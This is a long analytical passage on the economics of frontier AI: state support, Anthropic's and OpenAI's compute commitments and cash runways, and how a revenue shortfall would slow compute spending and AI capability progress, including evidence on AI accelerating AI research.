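A government loan guarantee can move much more money than a government contract. If a developer would pay 9% interest on a $100 billion loan for data centres, but only 5% with a federal promise to cover any default, the promise saves it $4 billion a year. The government spends nothing at first. If the developer later fails and its chips sell for $40 billion, taxpayers lose $60 billion, but the loan will already have funded the chips and the research done on them.

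In November 2025, OpenAI's Sarah Friar suggested at a public event that the federal government might guarantee loans for AI computing. She withdrew the remark the same day, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five leading developers, so others would replace one that failed. It then emerged that OpenAI had written to the White House in October, asking it to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and to offer loans and guarantees to manufacturers that supply them.

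In April the Pentagon requested $20 billion for its Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies that matter for defence. The office already has authority to lend up to $200 billion, and American budget rules count only the expected loss on a loan. The $20 billion would therefore support the full $200 billion if the office expected to lose 10 cents on each dollar, but only $80 billion if it expected to lose 25 cents, as it might with a struggling AI company. The Pentagon says the money is for supply chains and "critical technologies", and doesn't mention AI developers. It also wants $1 billion for a fund that could invest in AI hardware. Both sums depend on the same stalled $350 billion package.

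The US government is further along in offering public land. DefenseScoop reports that in March 2026 the Army chose companies to build commercial data centres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, under a programme that leases out spare military land. Local zoning usually has less force on federal land, so a base could appeal to a company that keeps losing votes in towns. The House defence bill would require scrutiny of data centres on military bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026).

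If a large developer failed, a rescue might keep it in business without restoring its growth. In 2008 and 2009 the US government put about $80 billion into the car industry and later recovered about $70 billion. General Motors survived, but it closed factories and dropped several brands. Sacks's argument also works against a rescue. Voters might accept a rescue of a company that millions of people depend on, but ChatGPT's users can switch to Claude in an afternoon, as the boycotters did.

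### Money from the Gulf

MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Abu Dhabi is also building a huge data-centre campus, with OpenAI as one of its main users. These Gulf governments want profits, but they also want industries that will outlast their oil, so they may wait longer for a return than ordinary shareholders would.

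Gulf sovereign funds manage roughly $5 trillion. If they put another 5% of that into AI, the $250 billion would cover a little under four months of technology companies' infrastructure spending in 2026. The funds could easily support one or two developers through a bad year. To do more, they would have to sell other investments, probably at low prices if an AI crash had pulled down stock markets.

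War has also made the Gulf a riskier place to build data centres. In the first days of the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, drones hit three of Amazon's data-centre facilities. DefenseScoop describes this as probably the first such attack on a large American-run site. Gulf governments now also have to pay for air defences and repairs.

### China

The Chinese state already supplies a large share of the country's AI investment. Analysts at Bank of America estimated that China would spend up to $98 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025, with about $56 billion coming from government and about $24 billion from the large internet companies. In January 2025, the central government set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Several local governments own stakes in AI developers, hand out vouchers for computing time, and subsidise electricity for data centres that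 use Chinese chips.

Chinese developers are also cheap to support. Zhipu, one of the best known, lost about 3 billion yuan ($410 million) in 2024. OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than 25 times that. The gap may have narrowed as Zhipu has grown, but a rich Chinese city could afford to keep such a company alive without asking the central government.

Most consumers in China use chatbots for free, so they have little spending to withdraw. The owners of the most popular chatbots, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, fund them with revenue from advertising and online shopping. Chinese developers' low prices, and the models they give away, also limit what American developers can charge. If consumers and businesses everywhere became less willing to pay, American developers would probably suffer first, because they have much higher costs and depend more on sales.

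State support in China also has limits. Many local governments are deep in debt, and American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, however much money they have. The government's 2025 "AI Plus" plan focuses on getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices, so much of the public money goes to applying existing models. And if Second Thoughts is right that Chinese developers follow the American ones closely, Chinese subsidies would buy less progress once the Americans slowed down.

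### Would rivalry bring in state money?

One reason to think governments would step in is that they fear falling behind. Amodei writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and the Pentagon says it needs its AI projects to stay ahead of adversaries. If American developers ran short of money while Chinese ones carried on, few presidents would want to be the one who let China take the lead.

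Apollo is a good precedent for government funding of frontier AI. The Soviet Union put the first person into space in April 1961, and Kennedy proposed the moon landing six weeks later. NASA's budget rose eightfold in five years, even though almost no private customer wanted to go to the moon. Government funding for AI would be easier to justify, since armies and spy agencies can use it immediately. After a crash, the government could also buy chips and hire researchers cheaply. Anthropic's refusal has also given the Pentagon a reason to want models that no company can restrict.

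Money and timing are the main objections. The Pentagon asked for its $46 billion in April 2026, during a war and an AI race, and still did not have it seven months later. At the forecast rate for the year, technology companies would have spent about $460 billion on infrastructure in that time. Republican lawmakers who agreed that AI mattered still gave priority to missiles and aircraft. The Senate Armed Services Committee authorised the president's ordinary defence request of $1.15 trillion, which included no money for the new AI infrastructure. Even with the money, the Pentagon would need a year or more to build data centres, though it could rent or buy existing ones sooner if a crash had emptied them.

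Voters are another obstacle to government funding, as they were for Boeing's supersonic airliner. Even if cancelling a free account doesn't hurt a developer, people can vote against a politician who wants to give it $50 billion. Half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, so a bailout would be hard to defend. Rivalry with other countries also fades as a reason to spend. NASA's budget fell by more than a third between 1966 and 1970, and much of the fall came before the first moon landing.

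Whether governments would replace private money depends largely on why it ran out. If AI had disappointed its users, armed forces would probably cut back too, as DARPA did with Strategic Computing. If consumers had refused AI that still worked very well, governments would still have good reason to buy it. But most businesses would then keep buying it too, so developers would hardly need government money.

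## How soon would a revenue shortfall cut spending on compute?

A developer whose sales fell short would first spend the cash it already had, because governments would take months or years to replace the lost revenue. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had about $130 billion or more in cash. They had also signed long-term, hard-to-cancel contracts for chips. The cash and contracts would both delay a cut in spending on compute, but investors could make it happen sooner.

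### From lower sales to fewer chips

A developer that expected $100 billion of revenue this year but takes in $80 billion can cover the missing $20 billion from savings if it has $60 billion in the bank. Its compute may even grow, because capacity it ordered two years ago is still arriving. If the shortfall continues, its savings will be low by the second or third year, and it will try to sell shares or borrow. It has to spend less on compute only if investors refuse or ask too much.

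A company facing a revenue shortfall would first cut new orders, hiring and short-term compute rentals, which are easiest to stop. It would cut long leases last, because ending one means renegotiating it, finding another tenant or defaulting.

A cautious company could act much sooner, since its managers see the sales figures first and can stop signing contracts the same week. But those contracts would have supplied chips a year or more later, so the company's compute doesn't change until then. OpenAI has already scaled back its plans in this way, while it was far from running out of money. In November 2025 Sam Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years, and three months later the company was reportedly giving investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. The periods differ, but the second plan is clearly smaller.

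Short-term rentals are the main exception to these long delays. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts, according to its amended share prospectus (quoted in Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that pace, it spends $20 billion a year on compute that it could probably give up within months. If revenue fell short, it would also have little reason to keep this compute, since companies mostly rent expensive chips at short notice when they have more work than they expected.

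### Which compute falls with demand

The compute used to serve customers falls automatically when they make fewer requests, but research compute depends on what managers decide to spend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its roughly $7 billion compute budget on research in 2024. In 2025, the latest year with available figures, the split between research and serving was about even, so customers' share had grown.

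When customers leave, a developer needs fewer chips to serve those who remain. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, half serving customers and half doing research. If it loses a fifth of its requests, 10,000 chips fall idle. If its contract requires it to pay for those chips anyway, it can give them to its researchers at almost no extra cost, which raises research compute by 20%. A modest loss of customers could therefore speed up research for a while, as long as the company has enough cash to pay its bills without the lost revenue.

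Some chips are harder to switch from serving to training because they are designed for serving or sit in small sites near customers. The company might also prefer to rent out the spare capacity, as SpaceX does, though this would bring in less if many companies had spare chips at once. The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates in the same week that it published *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

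### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic had $895.4 billion in commitments on 2 November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). It has to pay $69.8 billion of this in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months and $451.6 billion before 2031, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

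Payments are therefore highest between late 2027 and 2030, when they average about $116 billion a year. After that they average about $30 billion a year, unless Anthropic signs more contracts, which it surely will if it is still growing.

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, finds that Anthropic owes three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, even if it never uses the capacity. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. But Anthropic pays only as the companies deliver the capacity, so if a data centre opens six months late, the bill is delayed by the same amount. Construction delays would leave Anthropic with more cash in the meantime but slow the growth of its compute.

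About $213.8 billion of the commitments, or nearly a quarter, is less firm because Anthropic can terminate the arrangements or because they begin only if certain conditions are met. The SpaceX contract, whose terms Willison (2026) quotes, shows how much a right to terminate can save. If Anthropic had given its 90 days' notice at the start of October 2026, it would have paid another $3.75 billion and avoided about $36 billion of payments up to May 2029. The total excludes the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts that fix no dollar amount.

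Anthropic's customers have committed to paying it much less than it has committed to spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that the company can record most of its revenue only after customers use its models. Contracts for future work apparently come to about $13.8 billion, less than Anthropic took in during the third quarter alone.

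Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that too little capacity would send customers to competitors, while too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. The company therefore planned for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expected to exceed about nine times out of ten. That is prudent, but it depends on the forecasts being good, and Anthropic has signed many of its largest contracts since then.

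### The cash in hand

Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity on 30 September, including cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. The credit line was probably about $15 billion, the size given in AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*. Subtracting it would leave about $132 billion of the company's own money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion ever raised. So the company had spent little of its investors' money, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive.

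Anthropic has since raised about $91.6 billion more through a share sale, which closed by 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The sale totalled $93.5 billion, up from the $81.3 billion first reported, because the banks running it used their option to buy extra shares. The rest of the money went to existing shareholders.

Seven other companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately. All seven make chips or sell computing, so some of this money will come back to them as sales. The $26.0 billion is more than a third of what Anthropic has to pay under its commitments in the following year. Anthropic received $117.6 billion from the two sales before fees.

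### If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing

How long Anthropic's money would last if sales stalled depends on several assumptions. In a harsh but simple case, revenue stays at its third-quarter level of $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year. Anthropic starts with the $146.6 billion of liquidity it had on 30 September and raises nothing more, not even the November money. It cancels no contracts, pays $69.8 billion for its commitments in the first year, and spreads the remaining $377.7 billion evenly over the three and a quarter years to the end of 2030. All its other costs come to $30 billion a year.

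The $30 billion figure is a guess, though a fairly cautious one. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, of which about $3 billion was share-based pay and charitable charges that used no cash. Compute and infrastructure made up a little over half of its expenses in the first half of the year. If that was still true in the third quarter, its other cash expenses ran at just over $20 billion a year. The $30 billion allows for more staff and for some compute outside the fixed contracts.

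In the first year, Anthropic spends $99.8 billion and takes in $67.8 billion, so its liquidity falls by $32.0 billion to $114.6 billion. From the second year, it spends about $146.2 billion a year and loses $78.4 billion. Then

time until the money runs out = 1 year + ($114.6 billion ÷ $78.4 billion a year) ≈ 2.5 years

The money runs out in about March 2029. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

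| What changes | Money lasts | Runs out in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 years | March 2029 |
| Revenue falls by half | 1.7 years | June 2028 |
| Every subscriber leaves (21% of revenue) | 2.1 years | October 2028 |
| Banks withdraw a $15 billion credit line | 2.3 years | January 2029 |
| Payments rise steadily, rather than jumping after a year | 2.8 years | July 2029 |
| Anthropic escapes the contracts it can cancel | 3.5 years | April 2030 |
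| Anthropic has the $117.6 billion it raised in November | 4.0 years | September 2030 |

The sixth case assumes that half of the $213.8 billion falls due before 2031, in line with the commitments as a whole, and that Anthropic avoids none of it in the first year.

If Anthropic lost every subscriber, including the businesses that pay for seats, it would have to cut spending on compute less than five months sooner. The sale of shares delays that cut by a year and a half. Investors' confidence matters far more for Anthropic than whether individuals keep paying for Claude.

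With the November money, Anthropic needs average revenue of about $73 billion a year to pay for everything in the example through the end of 2030. That is 8% above the third-quarter rate, and Sacra estimates that the company's run-rate had already reached $80 billion in October. If sales stayed at October's level for four years, Anthropic could meet these commitments. It would have about $29 billion left at the end of 2030, but it would probably need some of the extra compute that the example leaves out.

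A sensible company would cut spending before it ran out of money. If Anthropic wanted to keep enough cash to cover a year of losses, it would have to start cutting in March 2028 in the original case, about a year and a half after its revenue stopped growing.

### OpenAI's missed target

OpenAI is already facing a milder version of this, with its annualized revenue stuck near $50 billion. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says the company had expected $70 billion or more by the end of the year. Consumer and business spending both grew less than it had planned, even though more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT.

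So far there is no sign that OpenAI has cut its spending. The Information reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. These forecasts may not fully reflect the disappointing autumn.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a source familiar with OpenAI's finances as saying that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is money it can spend, it would last about three years at the expected rate. This is somewhat longer than in the harsh case for Anthropic, but OpenAI is really losing the money, while Anthropic's losses in the example are hypothetical. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, puts the two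 companies' latest quarterly operating losses at $13.5 billion and $567 million. (OpenAI's adjusted loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion.)

Investors have reacted much faster than OpenAI's spending on data centres has changed. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion and struggled to reach even that. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion. The $10 billion cut from the target would have paid for about three months of its expected losses in 2027.

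Slow sales are only one reason. Landymore also cites a wider fall in AI shares, fear of new regulation after the midterm elections, and investors' annoyance that OpenAI's accounts are hard to understand. Many of those investors had complained before anyone knew how weak November would be.

The news of the stalled revenue also lowered the share prices of OpenAI's suppliers. On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 12%. Nvidia's chief executive had just had a difficult Senate hearing, so the revenue report can't explain the whole fall. But a company like CoreWeave has to raise a lot of money to build, and a lower share price makes that more expensive. A revenue shortfall at a developer can therefore slow data centre construction long before the developer misses a payment.

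### Why investors move first

A share price depends on profits many years ahead, so it can fall a long way before this year's revenue does. In the simplest textbook formula,

value of a company = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

A company that will earn $10 billion next year is worth $250 billion if investors require a 10% return and expect profits to grow by 6% a year forever. If they start to expect 4% growth instead, its value falls by a third, to $167 billion, even though next year's profit is the same. AI companies are growing far too fast for this formula to price them, but their values are probably even more sensitive to expectations, because most of their profits are further away.

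A lower valuation makes it more expensive for a company to raise money. A company worth $1.5 trillion can raise $50 billion by giving new investors about 3% of itself, but at $500 billion it would have to give up about 9%. If the valuation falls far enough, the existing owners would rather spend less.

Still, investors can become more optimistic just as quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to above $110 in the week to 1 December, around the time stock indexes began to include them. The company's prospects can't have changed that much in a week. And while OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion, Anthropic had just raised almost six times as much, so investors were still willing to fund frontier AI but preferred another developer.

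### How research follows the market in medicine

Companies do less research when they expect a market to stay smaller permanently. Economists have studied the size of this effect most carefully in medicine, where they can count new products and see who might buy them.

In *Market Size in Innovation*, Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004) used changes in the age of the American population to study how market size affects the development of new drugs. A correlation between sales and innovation can't show which causes the other, because a good new drug creates its own market. But the baby boomers' aging didn't depend on what drug companies did. As the boomers reached middle age, the potential market for heart drugs grew and the market for drugs that young people use shrank. Acemoglu and Linn used surveys to estimate how much people of each age spent on each type of drug, then compared the predicted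 changes in each market with the number of new drugs that US regulators approved between 1970 and 2000.

They found that a 1% larger market attracted about 4% more new non-generic drugs. The estimates ranged from 4% to 6% for drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States.

In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), Pierre Dubois and three co-authors found a much weaker response. They used sales data from several countries to estimate a new drug's expected lifetime revenue, and used population and income to separate the effect of demand from the effect of the drugs themselves. Their preferred elasticity is 0.23, so a 1% larger market produces 0.23% more new drugs. They calculate that each additional drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue.

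Consumers supply about 28% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. If the market permanently shrank by that much, an elasticity of 0.23 would reduce innovation by about 7%, while an elasticity of 4 would reduce it by almost three-quarters. The two results probably differ partly because the studies measure different things. A 1% rise in the number of older Americans may accompany a much larger rise in expected sales, because other countries are also ageing and spending more on each patient. The later study measures revenue itself, so its result is easier to apply to a loss of revenue.

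Drug companies, like AI developers, spend heavily on research before they know whether a product will sell, and they need outside investors to believe in it. But a patent protects a drug for years, while a rival can match a new AI model within months. A drug also takes a decade or more to develop, so its maker can ignore a bad year more easily than an AI developer can.

A drug company that expects fewer patients with one disease can move its scientists to another. Both studies mainly compare one type of drug with another, so they are weaker evidence on whether total research rises or falls. An AI developer that loses consumers could similarly shift its research from better conversation to better programming, and much of the research would serve both. That is a reason to expect only a small cut in spending if only consumers leave. If businesses left too, developers would have no other market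 to turn to, and spending would probably fall by much more than 0.23% for each 1% of lost revenue.

### A model in which expectations pay for everything

Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, is a set of equations for the whole economy that treats the future as known, including the returns on investment. Spending on chips and research makes AI more capable, and more capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks that people now do. That raises output, which leaves more to invest. In each period, a planner with full knowledge of the future decides how much the economy should consume and how much it should invest in AI, factories and other capital. Very fast expansion costs extra, which limits how quickly investment can rise.

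Under the model's standard assumptions, the best policy is to invest trillions of dollars a year almost at once, many times what companies were spending when the model was published. Current consumer sales barely affect this result, because if AI will eventually do most work, it is worth building even if few people pay for a chatbot today. A weak quarter would reduce investment only if it lowered people's expectations, for example by suggesting that AI systems were less useful than they had seemed.

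But no real investor is in the planner's position. The planner counts every benefit to society, whereas a developer gets only what it can charge for, and the study of chatbots' value suggests that users keep most of the benefit. The planner also knows in advance that the investment will pay off. Epoch AI offers a more realistic version in which investors are uncertain. GATE helps show why spending can exceed revenue by so much, but it's a poor guide to how long shareholders will tolerate that.

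### Spending to stay in the race

Some developers might keep spending through a shortfall because they think falling behind would be worse. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to automate AI research. Google CEO Sundar Pichai said in 2024 that investing too little was much riskier than investing too much. Zuckerberg argued in 2025 that investing too little was a greater risk than wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars.

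A developer can rationally keep spending on compute despite a revenue shortfall. Suppose the first company to build some very powerful AI will gain $5 trillion, and a developer has a 30% chance of being first. If cutting $50 billion of spending would lower that chance to 25%, the cut would cost the developer 5% of $5 trillion, or $250 billion, on average. It should keep spending, even if it has no customers. If the prize is only $500 billion, the same cut would cost $25 billion on average, which is less than the $50 billion it saves, so the developer should make it.

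The argument therefore depends on how much the winner would gain and whether it could keep those gains. The record so far casts doubt on the second point, since OpenAI had a long head start with ChatGPT but Anthropic was earning more by 2026. Believers in the race would answer that AI which improves itself would make a lead grow, but nobody has yet been able to test that.

If every developer reasons this way, they may all spend an extra $50 billion and end up with the same chances as before. Each would be better off if all of them stopped, but each fears falling behind if it stops alone, so the spending can continue for longer than the prize justifies.

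Lenders have no reason to bet on a developer winning the race. Suppose a bank lends $100 at 9% to a developer that has a 30% chance of winning and will repay only if it wins. The bank can expect about $33 back. Even if the developer wins trillions, the bank gets no more than $109, so it cares whether ordinary sales will cover the interest.

Shareholders gain when their company wins, but they can own shares in several competitors. An investor with money in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's share sale. Such an investor does well whichever company wins, and has little reason to put more money into the one that is behind.

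The race argument has the most influence on spending where the people who believe it also control the money. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's founders hold shares that let them largely run the company. Investors who bought in November can sell their shares to someone else, which lowers the share price, but they can't take their money back from Anthropic. The founders could therefore keep spending through a shortfall for several years. OpenAI needs new money sooner and is having to ask for it from people who can refuse.

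### How the large technology companies differ

Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft face much less danger of running out of money, since their older businesses would keep paying for chips if AI sales disappointed. But they would also lose some AI customers. Anthropic owes three of them $276.2 billion, which they will receive in full only if it can pay. If it struggled to, they might well accept later or smaller payments, because Google and Amazon own large stakes in it and would prefer slow payment to its bankruptcy. They would also get the chips back and could use them for their own models.

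The large companies can also cut more quickly. Anthropic has promised its suppliers years of payments. Google mostly buys its equipment outright, so it can order less next quarter, although it also has long leases and half-built data centres. OpenAI is somewhere in between, because EconoTimes reports that it buys chips and servers directly more often than Anthropic does, so it needs more money upfront.

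Meta's response to falling sales in 2022 shows that a rich company can cut its planned spending within months. In October of that year, it said it would spend $34 billion to $39 billion on capital projects in 2023, much of it on AI. Investors were already unhappy about its spending on the metaverse, and its shares dropped by about a quarter in a day. Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of the shareholder votes and could have ignored investors, but within two weeks he announced 11,000 job cuts. By February, Meta had lowered the plan to between $30 billion and $33 billion, partly by redesigning its data centres, and it spent about $28 billion in 2023. Meta was never short of cash, and a year later its capital spending was rising again.

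## How much would lower spending slow AI capabilities?

When a developer cuts its spending, it gets fewer chips, but its researchers can still learn to get more out of each one. The effect on capabilities depends on how much progress comes from more chips rather than better methods, and on whether researchers can find better methods without more chips.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two sources of progress in a measure called effective compute:

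effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much less calculation newer methods need to reach the same ability. If a developer doubles its physical compute and finds a method that needs a third as much calculation, its effective compute rises sixfold.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the physical compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance every year. Multiplying these two rates gives roughly the same fivefold growth.

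Efficiency is much harder to measure, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, from Epoch AI, Dario Amodei and a study of prices, which all put efficiency gains between about 3 and 4 times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a figure as high as 60, but it measures the fall in compute needed to match an ability that an existing model already has, which is easier than reaching a new one.

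Each tenfold rise in effective compute has tended to add a similar amount of capability, so it makes sense to compare rates of progress using logarithms. If physical compute grows by a factor a each year and efficiency by a factor b, and physical compute then stops growing,

share of the former pace that remains = ln(b) ÷ ln(ab)

With a = 5 and b = 3, this is 1.10 ÷ 2.71, or 41%. A developer that kept its spending constant would do better, because each year the same money would buy 1.49 times as much compute as the year before.

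| Yearly growth in efficiency | Pace left if compute stops growing | Pace left if spending stays level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 30% | 47% |
| 3 times | 41% | 55% |
| 10 times | 59% | 69% |
| 50 times | 71% | 78% |

On these figures, AI would keep improving at a third to two-thirds of its old pace even if developers stopped adding chips. But this assumes that efficiency would grow just as fast without more compute, which is probably too optimistic.

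### Better methods need compute too

Some methods save more compute as models get larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

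They then estimated that developers had achieved a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023, at that year's much larger training scale. The switch to Transformers accounted for 352-fold, and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data accounted for another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes supplied 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes they tested helped about equally at every size and added little in total.

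If this is right, much of what looks like a steady supply of new ideas is developers using a few old ideas at ever larger scale. If compute stopped growing, they would keep the gains they had already made, but b would fall along with a. The evidence is thin, though. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the results rely on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

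Ho thinks better training data explains a large part of recent progress, because models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. For example, developers can train a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early model made this way, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Developers short of chips could keep doing this kind of work, although someone has to train the larger model first.

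Many algorithmic innovations also take little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model, GPT-2. He concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute needed to develop the more compute-intensive innovations has doubled each year.

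Barnett counts innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one helped. Half of the innovations could easily account for much less than half of the progress. An innovation that costs little to find may also save far more compute in a large model than in a small one, as the Transformer does.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and treat compute for experiments as the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. Over time, their model gives

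growth in efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in experimental compute

Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows half as fast, efficiency does too, so the overall pace of progress halves. If spending stayed flat, compute would grow 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold, and progress would continue at about 25% of its former pace. The simpler calculation gave 55% to 69%, assuming efficiency grows 3-fold to 10-fold a year.

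If compute stopped growing, progress in this model would slow gradually. Suppose efficiency had been tripling every year and β is 1, which means that the work needed for each further percentage gain rises in proportion to the efficiency already reached. With no increase in experiments, efficiency would be about 2.1 times its starting level after one year, 3.2 times after two, and 6.5 times after five, compared with 243 times after five years at the old pace.

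Whitfill and his co-authors tested part of this model on two families of language models, each with several sizes trained by the same methods. More compute improved the models about as predicted, although the gains levelled off somewhat at the top. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't show that researchers need ever more compute to find better methods. So the 25% figure is a reasonable low estimate rather than a likely outcome.

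### What would survive a shortfall

If spending fell, developers and cloud companies would still have the chips they had already bought. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The world's stock had tripled that year, so about 13 million were new. If buyers had kept spending at the 2025 level and no chips had worn out, the stock would still have doubled in 2026, then grown by about 74% in 2027 and 63% in 2028.

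The leading developers also use only part of this stock. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, and even with the labs at Google and Meta included, the leaders probably had less than half of the world's compute. If weak demand hit other AI companies harder, the leaders could take over their chips and keep increasing their own compute for a few years while the world's total barely rose.

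A glut of AI chips would make them cheaper to rent. If a developer's budget and chip rents both fell by 40%, the developer could afford as much compute as before. But lower rents only help with chips it has yet to rent, and Anthropic has already committed to paying for most of its compute years ahead.

Researchers would also keep what they had learned. The Transformer design is published, and anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors could sell its trained models, which would be among its most valuable assets.

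Existing abilities would probably also keep getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), also by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Better algorithms account for about a threefold drop each year, and cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest. Prices might fall more slowly with fewer competitors, but companies could still spread today's AI through the economy for years without training a better model.

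### AI that does AI research

A developer can also use its best model to build the next one. If the model is worth more to the developer's own researchers than to its customers, the developer has a good reason to keep buying compute even when sales are weak.

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

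METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

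To double the overall pace of AI progress, AI must speed up researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that part of progress comes from larger training runs, so efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding more efficient methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of efficiency gains rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done. The required speedup grows as they use up the easier ideas, and Cotra's final estimate is roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times.

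Estimates were far lower earlier in the year. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guessed that AI was making the company's staff work about 1.55 times as fast, and that a fourfold speed-up in their work would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. The two posts agree fairly well on how much faster work speeds up progress, and differ mainly on how much faster people were working. Part of that difference may reflect a real speed-up, since Anthropic released several stronger models between the two posts.

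Programmers at other AI developers also seem to be getting more done. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed a very large piece of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. That is a big increase, but writing code is only one part of research.

### Does compute still limit automated research?

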